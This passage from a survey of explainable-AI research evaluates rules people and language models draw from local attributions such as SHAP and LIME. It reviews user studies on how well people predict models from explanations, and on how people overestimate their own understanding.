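Sharpness is needed because anyone can reach a validity of 100% by making the range wide enough. Subtracting it from 1 gives a baseline, which is the validity the rule would have if the words it covers were no different from other words. (Where exact attributions recur, the formula leaves U's own value out of the range, so that a rule loses nothing for correctly predicting a common value.)

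In one film review, the word "memorable" has a SHAP value of 0.48, on a scale where the largest value in the test set is 1. A reader might conclude that any word more positive than "memorable", such as "flawless", has an attribution of at least 0.48. This rule covers 1.6% of words and is right for 3.1% of those. Only 0.2% of all words have attributions that high, which gives the rule a sharpness of 99.8%. Very positive words are therefore about 15 times as likely as words overall to reach 0.48, so the reader is right that they matter more but greatly overestimates how much.

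Widening the range to [−0.01, 1] raises the validity to 90.4%, but 71.4% of all words also fall in that range. The wider rule means little more than that very positive words rarely count against a film. The reader's other conclusion, that words like "for" hardly matter, is also weakly supported, since a range of −0.05 to 0.05 covers only 64% of such words.

The same test distinguishes models A and B. Someone who has seen only the explanation at (1, 1) might infer that x₁ has an attribution of 0.5 whenever it equals 1. Across all four inputs, this rule is always right for model B but right only half the time for model A.

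Rules can be combined by ranking them, so that a word covered by several rules gets the range of the highest-ranked one, or by intersecting their ranges. For example, if verbs should lie between −0.4 and 0.4 and strongly positive words between 0.3 and 1, intersection means a strongly positive verb should lie between 0.3 and 0.4. Zhou and colleagues never found intersection preferable in practice.

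### Generalising from 1, 10 or 30 explanations

Zhou and colleagues used these measures to evaluate the common practice of reading a few explanations and generalising. They explained a sentiment model that is 95.6% accurate and simulated three ways of drawing rules from the explained sentences:

- *Belief-guided:* The reader expects words with above-average sentiment to have above-average attributions, and stop words ("the", "of") to have attributions near zero. The explanations only adjust the thresholds.
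- *Quantile-fitting:* The reader has no expectations and uses the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the attributions seen for each of the two groups.
- *Word-level:* The reader makes a separate rule for every word seen, allowing a margin of 0.03 on each side of the observed values.

The table gives the validity of the resulting rules on held-out sentences, with the baseline in brackets. The figures for random selection are averages over five draws.

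| Way of generalising | 1 random | 10 random | 30 random | 30 by submodular pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-guided, positive words | 63% (43%) | 71% (48%) | 66% (44%) | 64% (41%) |
| Belief-guided, stop words | 58% (47%) | 56% (44%) | 57% (45%) | 50% (40%) |
| Quantile-fitting, positive words | 45% (44%) | 75% (68%) | 82% (74%) | 88% (83%) |
| Quantile-fitting, stop words | 73% (67%) | 84% (75%) | 86% (76%) | 82% (71%) |
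| Word-level | 41% (32%) | 68% (52%) | 78% (61%) | 73% (58%) |

Rules based on a single explanation are unreliable, and for three of the five rows the standard deviation of their validity between draws exceeded 20 points. Reading more explanations seems to help quantile-fitting a great deal. But for positive words, most of the improvement comes from wider ranges, since validity rises by 37 points between 1 and 30 cases and the baseline rises by 30.

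Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong prior beliefs can mislead, because the belief-guided rules have low validity. Those beliefs look better when the rules are compared with their baselines. With 30 random cases, the belief-guided rule for positive words beats its baseline by 22 points, more than any other rule does. The belief behind it has some basis, but the rule is wrong about a third of the time because its range is narrow.

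Submodular pick, which favours cases with features the reader has not yet seen, raises the coverage of the word-level rules from 51% to 57% at 30 cases. But it lowers validity in four of the five rows, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of common words in its selection. By then there are also more than 500 word-level rules, and similar words often have very different ranges, so a person could hardly learn them.

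### A nine-rule summary of the sentiment model

Zhou and colleagues then wrote a better summary by hand. They wrote the rules using 300 sentences and tested them on 1,910 others. Their software highlights words that no rule covers or that a rule gets wrong, and adjusts a rule's thresholds to reach a chosen validity, here about 90%. In the table, the baseline is again the share of all words whose attributions fall in the rule's range.

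| Words | Range of attributions | Coverage | Validity | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negations | −1 to 0.002 | 1.2% | 89.5% | 34.9% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 | 3.2% | 91.6% | 16.5% |
| Other strongly negative words | −1 to −0.01 | 1.2% | 89.9% | 28.6% |
| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 5.1% | 91.9% | 60.0% |
| Weakly negative words | −1 to 0.05 | 5.7% | 91.7% | 68.6% |
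| Names of people | −0.06 to 0.1 | 2.4% | 90.9% | 71.6% |
| Stop words | −0.07 to 0.12 on average | 47.5% | 90.8% | 76.5% |
| Words with no sentiment | −0.15 to 0.15 | 17.1% | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| Weakly positive words | −0.11 to 1 | 15.4% | 91.2% | 88.7% |

Together, the rules cover every word. On the held-out sentences, their validity is 89.4% and their sharpness is 26.2%, so the baseline is about 74%. Most of the advantage over the baseline comes from a few kinds of word. The rules for negations and strongly negative words are far better than their baselines, but they cover less than 6% of words. The last three rules in the table cover 80% of words and beat their baselines by 14, 6 and 3 percentage points.

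Writing the rules still corrected several impressions. After reading some explanations, Zhou and colleagues thought that names of actors and directors pushed the model towards a positive prediction. The measurements showed that names have small attributions, some positive and some negative. Stop words, which ought to be irrelevant, sometimes had more influence than strongly emotional words, and their attributions tended to be positive. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model scores ungrammatical sentences more negatively, and that SHAP makes a sentence ungrammatical when it hides a stop word.

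A summary like this predicts attributions rather than the model's output. A sentence's SHAP values determine its prediction, but the summary's ranges are too wide for their sum to be of much use. For instance, two strongly positive words could together contribute anything from 0.02 to 2.

### The paraphrase model

The second model decides whether two questions mean the same thing and is 90.7% accurate. Zhou and colleagues explained its predictions with LIME, wrote eleven rules from 500 examples, and tested the rules on about 40,000 others. The rules had a validity of 90.0% and a sharpness of 29.1%.

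Some of these rules describe relations between words. If a word occurs in both questions, its two attributions should be similar. The margin needed for 90% validity is 0.07 when the model predicts "not a paraphrase" and 0.18 when it predicts "paraphrase". In pairs the model classifies as not paraphrases, a word that occurs in only one question usually counts against a paraphrase, with an attribution between −0.35 and 0.01. For pairs classified as paraphrases, Zhou and colleagues found no range for such words that was both 90% valid and at least 10% sharp.

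They had not expected this asymmetry, which also appeared in all their other rules. They explain it by suggesting that the model rejects pairs by default. The two questions in many rejected pairs are unrelated, so deleting a word changes little, whereas accepting a pair depends on every part of both questions.

Each of the eleven rules applies only to pairs with a particular verdict, so they help to interpret a verdict but not to predict it.

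For comparison, Zhou and colleagues automatically created a rule for each word, giving a range around its average attribution. At nearly the same sharpness, these 2,000 or more rules had a validity of 84.4% and covered 82.3% of the words in the held-out pairs.

### Why the rules are so loose

Low sharpness may mean that the model is irregular, that the explanation method is poor, or that the rules lack the vocabulary to describe a pattern that exists. These results do not show which applies, because Zhou and colleagues used only one explanation method for each model. Applying both SHAP and LIME to both models would have helped distinguish the first two possibilities.

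Even a simple model can look irregular when the rules describing it lack the right vocabulary. In model A, a rule that mentions only x₁ must allow attributions of both 0.5 and −0.5 if it is to be always valid, so its sharpness is 50%, the lowest possible in this case. A rule that gives x₁ an attribution of 0.5 when the features are equal and −0.5 when they differ is always valid and perfectly sharp. For the sentiment model, Zhou and colleagues could describe a word only by its sentiment, part of speech, grammatical role, frequency and whether it was a name. None of these captures how the word interacts with the rest of the sentence. They acknowledge that rules work less well when an important property is missing, and they suspect that attributions to single words cannot represent such interactions anyway.

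The explanation method can also produce good scores for a false claim. In the earlier example with three kinds of applicant, the rule "employment always has an attribution of zero" scores 100% on both validity and sharpness, even though employment decides the outcome for all applicants under 65.

Sometimes a rule fails because the test is faulty. Zhou and colleagues also tested rules about the sentiment model's output, using software that rewrites sentences. Replacing a name should change the predicted probability by at most 0.05, and this held 91% of the time. Negating a sentence should reverse the predicted sentiment, but this held for only 30% of sentences. Inspection showed that the software had often negated a part unrelated to the sentiment, or had not negated the sentence at all.

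The main practical obstacle is labour. Each set of rules took about three hours to write, even with the software, and someone first has to think of suitable properties for every new task. Zhou and colleagues hoped for methods that would propose rules automatically.

### Language models that write and check rules

Language models can now suggest the missing vocabulary. *UNMASK* (2026) asks one for superficial patterns that a text classifier might exploit, including certain words, measurable properties such as length or punctuation, and comparisons between two input texts. The matching words of the paraphrase model would be one such comparison. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) starts from words that are important to a classifier for no obvious reason and asks a language model what broader writing habit might explain them. It then tests whether these hypotheses predict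 which reviews are fake, including in new data.

Some patterns are hard to find by reading examples. People usually interpret an internal feature of a language model by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, but those texts do not show what suppresses it. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) automatically extracted rules for features of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found many patterns that suppress features, even in the first layer. Describing a single feature well typically took around 100 rules of the simplest kind.

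*CFIRE* (2025) builds rules for tabular models without a human author. For each class, it collects local explanations of the cases the model assigns to that class, finds sets of features that are often important together, and builds rules from those sets. The rules describe the model's classes rather than its attributions.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much attributions help a language model write a general rule from ten cases. They trained small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a randomly drawn decision tree over ten named features. They gave GPT-5.1 ten decisions, with or without attributions, and had it write a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to the other 90 inputs.

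For trees that use one feature, rules written without attributions predicted 94% of the decisions, and rules written with the best attribution method predicted 97%. For trees that use four features, the figures were 57% and 61%. Always giving the more common answer would be right 50 to 60% of the time, so the four-feature rules were of little use. Attributions did improve the choice of features in those rules, raising it from 34% to 57% on a score that penalises both missing and superfluous features. The rule writer had a better idea of which features mattered but still did not know how the model used them.

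A more capable rule writer might not have done much better, because a tree of depth four has 16 branches and at least six had no example in the ten cases. In keeping with this, attributions helped most when examples were scarcest, adding about ten points with only three cases.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) removed this restriction by letting GPT-6 Astra run the model on any inputs it chose. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 further copies, each with one planted flaw, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. Without receiving any local explanations, GPT-6 Astra had to write a formula that reproduced each model and list the model's problems.

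Its formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs on average, compared with 95.9% for a simpler formula fitted by an analyst. But its formulas had a median of 128 terms, against the analyst's 42, and Liu and Yang concede that no clinician could take in such a formula at a glance. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but the instructions named the three kinds of flaw, and a script written to look for them found all 24. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study by Liu and Yang, likewise found that a few lines of code do as well once someone knows what kind of problem to look for.

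GPT-6 Astra was much less reliable about how far its findings applied. It reported 1,089 problems that a program could check against the model's average behaviour, and 60% failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but too small to count. Another 79 held for at least 5% of patients but not on average, the same mistake made by the reader who generalised from "memorable". The remaining 164 could not be found in the model, though some may hold for the one kind of patient that GPT-6 Astra had examined.

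Checks like these can become part of writing the rule. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent states which visual attributes an image model relies on. A separate language model then describes images that should score high or low if the statement is correct, and an image generator produces them. If the scores do not match these predictions, the agent revises its statement, for up to ten rounds. The test images all follow from the statement, so they may not expose a pattern that it leaves out. The agent in *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains small models on mathematical data, derives a conjecture from them, and searches for counterexamples. In one investigation, the agent used the importance scores of a tree-based model to rediscover a known theorem, but counterexamples refuted its attempt to extend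 the theorem.

Researchers also test explanations by having a language model read them and predict a classifier's output on new texts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) found that the language model mostly solves the classification task itself. In the paper's tests, the classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so always giving the correct class would score 50%. Language models that knew only the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets, so they reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations usually raised the scores only slightly. Two explanation methods had the same average score even though, for a classifier that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons, one presented "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against "dentist" and the other presented "Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for it.

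Replacing the class names with numbers prevents this shortcut but creates another, because the highest-scoring explanation was then one that revealed the names. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a control and testing mostly on the classifier's mistakes. The experiments of Zhong and colleagues are less vulnerable because their decision trees are random, so knowing about cars does not help a language model guess which cars the tree will accept.

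## Experiments: can people predict the model after seeing local explanations?

Poché and colleagues gave explanations to a language model and had it predict a classifier's output. People can take the same test, called *forward simulation*. The person studies some of a model's predictions, usually with explanations, and then predicts the model's output for new inputs. An answer is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong.

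Someone guessing between two labels will predict the model's output correctly about 50% of the time, and a person who knows the subject can often do better just by solving the task, as the language model did. To measure what the explanations add, researchers therefore need a second group that sees the same predictions without explanations, which some of the experiments below lacked.

### Why people's own ratings are a poor substitute

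Many researchers ask people whether they understand the model, which is much easier than testing whether they can predict it. But people tend to believe they understand a mechanism better than they do until they are asked to explain or use it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named this tendency the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002, found that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena after trying to explain them.

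They proposed four causes. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they see. People also mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work together. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, and they rarely practise giving one. SHAP values seem likely to encourage the second mistake, because they give every feature a name and a number but don't show how the features interact.

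In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), Schuff, Adel and Vu compared how predictable a system feels with how well people can predict it. They wrote a six-item questionnaire on the feeling and gave it to 200 people who had used a classifier that rates restaurant reviews by adding up a fixed score for each word. Participants saw 20 reviews with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new sentences. Those who saw each word's importance as a heatmap felt better able to predict the system than those who saw the same numbers as a bar chart, but the format had no detectable effect on their accuracy. Adding random noise to the word scores lowered accuracy but did not lower how predictable the system felt.

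Across all participants, the correlation between feeling and accuracy was only 0.05. In a more flexible statistical model, higher ratings were associated with moderately better predictions. But the ratings did not reflect a change that made the system much harder to predict.

### A loan model explained with SHAP values

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who use local explanations. They trained a random forest of 100 decision trees to predict the risk that a borrower would miss a payment. The model uses seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents, each with two to four possible values, so it can distinguish only 384 kinds of applicant.

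Participants acted as private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk for each. Red cells marked values that raised the risk, and blue cells marked values that lowered it. Hovering over a cell showed its SHAP value. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%. Participants could load another 16 requests as often as they liked. They could also test their ideas by entering an invented applicant to see what the model would predict, which most readers of explanations cannot do.

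Forty people from a university mailing list took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part online alone. Few in either group had practical knowledge of AI. They rated their understanding of the model up to five times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the features the model uses, a 4 meant they understood the features' relative importance, and a 7 meant they also understood the effects of individual values and possible interactions. The table gives the average ratings.

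| Participants had just | Moderated group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| studied 16 predictions without explanations | (skipped) | 4.33 |
| explored the table with SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| written 50 to 100 words on how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| taken a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seen their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants predicted which of five risk bands the model would put an applicant in, and in two, they picked which of three applicants it would give the highest or lowest risk. The moderated group got an average of 2.85 right and the online group 2.66, while guessing would give 1.86. Their band predictions were off by an average of 1.07 and 1.22 bands respectively, compared with 1.7 for guessing. Participants had learned something about the model, but they still got about two thirds of the questions wrong.

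By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the SHAP values. In the moderated group, 48% lowered their rating when they tried to write an explanation. The online group's ratings hardly changed until people saw their test results, when 67% lowered them. Taking the test did not lower the average rating in either group, so people evidently did not notice how many questions they were getting wrong. The online group's final average was lower than its average before seeing any explanations.

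Anyone might lower a rating after a bad mark. The moderated group's ratings fell after the writing task, before anyone had received a mark, so that drop is better evidence for the illusion. The experiment does not show whether the SHAP values improved people's predictions, because everyone who took the test had seen them.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked. They used the colours to get an overview and looked for cells that did not fit. One went through the table column by column, looking for "global heuristics that always apply". Another sorted the table, called up new requests in quick succession and soon decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else. This participant believed this until an exception turned up.

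Participants reasoned mostly from exceptions. When they found one, they often copied the applicant into the row for invented cases and changed one value at a time, or compared two applicants directly. These are sensible ways to find an interaction, and all six realised that the model had some. They had more trouble generalising from what they found. Some remembered only part of a pattern, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Some said they could not tell when to generalise from an exception and when to ignore it. Others assumed that effects are steady, so that if two dependents change the risk in one direction, one dependent should change it less in the same direction. When the model didn't follow this pattern, they called it illogical.

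Chromik and colleagues conclude that people understood the individual explanations but struggled to judge how representative they were. Some participants asked for groups of similar applicants for whom the features have consistent effects, which a regional explanation provides.

### Comparing explanations with no explanation

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, included the comparison group that the loan experiment lacked. He asked 400 adults in France to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. A quarter got no explanation, a quarter got SHAP values, and a quarter got two counterfactuals, one for the loan's amount and one for its duration. The rest saw a points table containing the whole rule of a simpler model.

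Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they could predict the result of another application. They then answered two questions about how the algorithm would react to a change in other features, such as owning life insurance instead of a car, and two about how to change the amount and duration to improve their chances.

| Explanation | Felt ability to predict another application (1 to 7) | Questions on other features (out of 2) | Questions on amount and duration (out of 2) |
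|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| SHAP values | 4.31 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.05 |
| Points table | 5.02 | 1.22 | 1.36 |

SHAP values made people feel better able to predict the outcomes of other applications but did not improve their predictions. The SHAP group understood the values, scoring highest of all the groups (1.52 out of 2) when asked whether their instalment rate and years of employment had counted for or against them. But the values only showed how features had affected their own case, not what would happen if a feature changed.

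Counterfactuals helped with the two features they mentioned and lowered the score on the others. John-Mathews suggests that they distract people from the rest of the model. That may be right, but "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer, so some of the drop could come from people who gave that answer because they realised that a counterfactual about the amount doesn't show how life insurance affects the prediction. Three of the four groups scored below 1, the average that tossing a coin for each question would give. Surprisingly, asking for more money also improved the applicant's chances in this model, which may be why people without an explanation did so badly on the last two questions.

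Each of these participants saw only one decision. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave people many more examples and did find a benefit. Sixty-four people with technical backgrounds predicted whether a neural network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photos. For each photo, they could study 12 similar photos and the network's predictions for them, half of which were wrong. Some participants also saw saliency maps for these 12 examples, with colours marking the pixels that counted for or against the label, but they never saw a map for the photo they had to make a prediction about.

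People with maps predicted 60.7% of the verdicts and people without them 55.1%. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than one additional correct prediction across the 14 photos. Both groups scored below the 71% they would have achieved by always answering "yes", because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photos, including four that did not contain it. Participants did not know how often the network reported the animal. They tended to expect the network to be right, which it was for only six of the photos. They predicted 79% of its correct verdicts, 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses.

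The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When people were asked what the network was sensitive to, 84% of the features mentioned by those with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% for those without maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a map cannot highlight contrast or lighting, which may also affect the classification, and that it does not show how much the score would change if the legs were hidden.

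*Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar gap in an experiment with a fake-news detector. Participants used the detector while choosing news stories to share. For the last four stories, they had to guess its verdict before seeing it. People who had seen heatmaps of important keywords guessed 54.65% correctly, and people who had also seen the importance of related articles and sources guessed 62.2% correctly. These two groups differed significantly, but no group did significantly better than people who had seen only the detector's verdicts and confidence. With four guesses per person, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

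In their written comments, however, 63.5% of the people with keyword heatmaps said that the detector relied on keywords, compared with 17.9% of those without explanations. Mohseni and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations improved people's mental models. The explanations did teach people what kind of evidence the detector used, but not how it turned that evidence into a verdict. One participant twice felt sure of understanding the detector, but later thought that only one of the four guesses had been right and concluded that "maybe I didn't understand anything that well". Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern when a language model wrote the rules, with attributions improving its choice of features far more than its predictions.

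### More varied examples

Which cases people see may matter as much as how many. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 46 people with experience in data science, of whom 24 were given LIME explanations and 22 SHAP explanations. The model was a small neural network that sorts Boston homes into three price classes. The researchers renamed its five features F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had reasoned from what they knew about things like crime rates instead of from the explanations.

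Participants first studied an explanation for one home from each class, then predicted the model's output for two new homes, both of which the model misclassified. They got 35 of 92 answers right, or 38%, compared with 33% expected from guessing among three classes. They then studied explanations for cases close to the borders between classes, including misclassified homes and counterfactual examples, and answered the same questions again, getting 54 right, or 59%. Correct answers rose from 20 to 31 with LIME and from 15 to 23 with SHAP.

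It makes sense that cases near a border would help, since three typical homes give little idea of where one class ends and the next begins. But some of the improvement may have come from a second attempt, because the two test homes were the same both times and no group answered twice without seeing new examples.

The interviews revealed problems with the displays. Each SHAP plot had its own scale, so a feature with a tiny effect could have a long bar if the other effects were tiny too. Participants took these bars to mean a strong influence. LIME gave different ranges of F1 for two low-price homes, which looked like a contradiction. Only one participant said the first set of explanations was enough to deal with a new home.

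### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Besides failing to learn things, people in these experiments drew conclusions that the explanations did not support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. Its 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict disease risk: a chart of each feature's importance to the model as a whole, a map of how the prediction for one patient changes with two of the features, a counterfactual, and the model itself, which was either a logistic regression or a small decision tree.

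For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could determine from the explanation whether the first statement was true, but not the second. For example, the second statement might be that the two features shown in a map were the most influential of all seven. The map gives no information about the other five, so the right answer is "impossible to infer".

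Participants judged the first kind of statement correctly 85% of the time for the map, 68% for the importance chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. They did much worse at recognising when an explanation did not contain the answer. Even with the counterfactual, where they did best, only 39% were right. People found the map and the importance chart easiest to read, but they also read too much into these two most often. People who got the first kind of statement right were no better at the second.

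People who wrongly thought they could judge the second statement were significantly more confident than those who realised they could not, both with the importance chart and with the model itself.

Participants also over-read in the other direction, drawing conclusions about single cases from an explanation of the whole model. The importance chart showed how much each feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. Yet many people accepted or rejected the claim that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even a signed SHAP value does not justify a conclusion like this. Some participants may have relied on what they knew about diabetes instead of the chart, but they would still have formed a belief about the model without evidence.

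Xuan and colleagues used simple models and made sure every explanation was faithful, so a poor approximation could not have misled participants.

### Faithful and unfaithful explanations of a simple rule

Explanations of real models are often less accurate than that. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by inventing a classifier with a known rule. Each input is a jagged curve of 200 points that contains a bump or a dip 30 points wide. The classifier answers A for a bump and B for a dip. The rest of the curve has random peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the bump or dip is hard to find without help. One of four groups of participants saw a heatmap that marked it correctly. For the other three, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the marked stretch was in the right place.

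The 200 participants predicted the answers for 20 curves with feedback and then for another 20 without it. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

| Overlap of heatmap with the relevant stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

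Guessing gives 50%, so the two least accurate heatmaps were almost useless. The difference between the top two groups could be due to chance. With a perfect heatmap, people tended either to work out the rule or to stay near 50%. In that group, 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while nobody got more than 15 with an overlap of 70% or less.

More than half of the people with perfect heatmaps did not reach 16, even though the rule was very simple. The heatmaps correctly marked the areas that mattered, but people still had to work out what to look for in them. Many wrong descriptions mentioned the curve's overall trend or its variability, and 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighted areas, not the curve.

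Participants again had little idea of how well they were doing. In the group with perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, whose accuracy was close to chance, 40% and 37% agreed. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect, but mostly did not correlate with it when the heatmaps were imperfect.

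Baer and colleagues also showed heatmaps on the test curves, so they measured whether people could use an explanation to predict an output, which is easier than predicting it from the input alone. Because they had no group without heatmaps, the results do not show whether a badly placed heatmap is worse than none.

### Predicting complex algorithms without explanations

People can sometimes predict a complicated model without any explanations. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants learned nothing else about the algorithm. They then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher.

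Accuracy was highest for algorithms that met three conditions, and close to guessing for those that failed at least one:

- *Available:* the concept behind the ranking comes readily to mind when people look at the posts. It does not mean that anyone has told them the rule.
- *Compact:* people can think of the ranking as a single concept. Likes, views and reposts together make up "engagement", but a mixture of likes, politeness and recency has no such unity.
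- *Aligned:* the algorithm applies the concept in the same way as the person would.

People accurately predicted some algorithms that use a large language model but failed to predict some that only count certain words, so an algorithm's internal complexity did not determine whether people could predict it. For instance, an algorithm that ranks posts by the number of first-person pronouns is very simple, but few readers would think of pronouns.

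The claim that these conditions are sufficient is close to true by definition, because someone who recognises the right concept and applies it as the algorithm does will predict the algorithm correctly. The more informative result is that people recognise some concepts from a ranked list alone, but a simple formula does not guarantee that they will recognise the concept.

This helps explain why attributions have such modest effects. Popowski and colleagues note that feature importance can make a concept more available by directing attention to the right features. But it cannot make a model compact or aligned. In the loan model used by Chromik and colleagues, features interacted in ways that participants could not combine into one idea, and dependents affected the predictions in ways that contradicted their expectations. In the experiment with curves, the rule was compact, but most people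 still did not think of it when they saw a perfect heatmap.

### Why people predict so poorly

Seeing too few examples is certainly part of the problem. Nobody could infer a credit model from one refusal, and seeing cases near a border probably helped the participants in the study by Jalali and colleagues. But the lenders could call up as many requests as they wanted, and the people who studied curves had 20 examples of a single rule. In the group with perfect heatmaps, average accuracy was already reliably above chance by the seventh curve, so the people who learned the rule probably did so early. More examples of the same kind might not have helped the others.

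People also scored lower when they misread a display, as they did when the scales of the SHAP plots changed. Designers could fix such displays fairly easily. But a better display would have been little help to the people who saw SHAP values in the French experiment, because they read the values correctly and still could not say how the algorithm would treat a different application.

The effect of the models' irregularity is harder to assess. Interactions clearly confused the lenders. The review classifier that Schuff and colleagues used only adds up word scores, so it has no interactions. Yet people who saw explanations were not detectably better at predicting it than people who saw none. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the heatmaps and bar charts showed how important each word was but not whether it counted for or against the restaurant. The curves are a better test, because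 the rule was regular and the explanation perfect, and most people still did not master the rule.

Low effort seems to matter least. The moderated lenders spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the table, compared with 3.8 minutes for the online group, but got only 0.19 more questions right. This comparison is rough because the two groups came from different populations. The people who predicted the image network were paid £0.50 for each correct answer and still found the task hard.

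No experiment has varied all four causes together, so any ranking of them is partly guesswork. The most consistent finding is that people learn from attributions which features matter, but have to work out for themselves how the model uses them. Some experiments add a global explanation, or a warning about an explanation's limits, to test whether providing some of the missing information helps.

### What forward simulation leaves unmeasured

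A person can pass the test without knowing the rule. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 curves with perfect heatmaps, 12 named the rule, nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some of the nine may have known more than they could put into words. With 85% overlap, nine of the 17 people who named the rule still failed the test, predicting fewer than 16 curves.

A low score does not always mean poor understanding either. The noisy review classifier was partly random, so even someone who understood it perfectly would have made some wrong predictions. The random part of the curves could also hide a bump or a dip, so a person who applied the rule perfectly might not have scored 100%.

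Scores also depend heavily on which inputs the researchers choose. Both test homes in the experiment with LIME and SHAP were misclassified, as were eight of the 14 photos. Errors make good test cases because people cannot predict them just by solving the task themselves. But a score of 60% on such a set does not mean that people would predict 60% of the model's outputs in ordinary use, and it is not comparable with 60% on another set.

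Global understanding also includes knowing where one's understanding of the model fails, which a count of correct predictions does not measure. Two people might each predict seven outputs out of ten correctly, but one might know which three are doubtful while the other is equally sure of all ten. Chromik and colleagues asked for a confidence rating with every prediction and found that the online group was more confident than the moderated group, although its answers were further from the truth. The "cannot infer" option that Xuan and colleagues offered comes closer to measuring this knowledge, but it tests whether people know the limits of an explanation rather than the limits of their own understanding of the model. A direct test would let people decline to predict and then check whether the cases they declined were the ones they would have got wrong.

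## Experiments: adding a global view or stating an explanation's limits

People who read local explanations tend to learn which features matter but not how the model uses them, and they rarely notice what they are missing. Researchers have tried adding a global explanation, telling people what an explanation leaves open, and letting them explore explanations with the help of text. These changes might improve people's predictions of what the model will do, their own decisions, their confidence, or only their satisfaction. These outcomes often don't improve together, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

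### Global explanations with and without local ones

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, explained an image network with concepts such as "striped" instead of pixels. They trained a simple classifier to separate the network's internal responses to striped images from its responses to other images, which gives a direction that stands for "striped". The local score for an image estimates how much movement in that direction contributes to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a neutral one, such as a white square. The global score averages these local scores over many images of the same class.

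The experiment tested these scores on 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners. For each of 40 images, participants predicted whether the network's first choice would be "zebra". Everyone received basic facts about the network, including how often it recognises zebras. One group got nothing else, another also saw the global scores for six concepts, and a third saw the global scores and the local scores for each image. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

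| Images | No explanation | Global | Global and local |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 69% | 65% | 82% |
| Network right | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| Network wrong (11 images) | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| People disagreed on the label (10 images) | 65% | 58% | 72% |

(The last three rows imply overall averages of about 66%, 65% and 78%, so the published figures do not quite fit together.)

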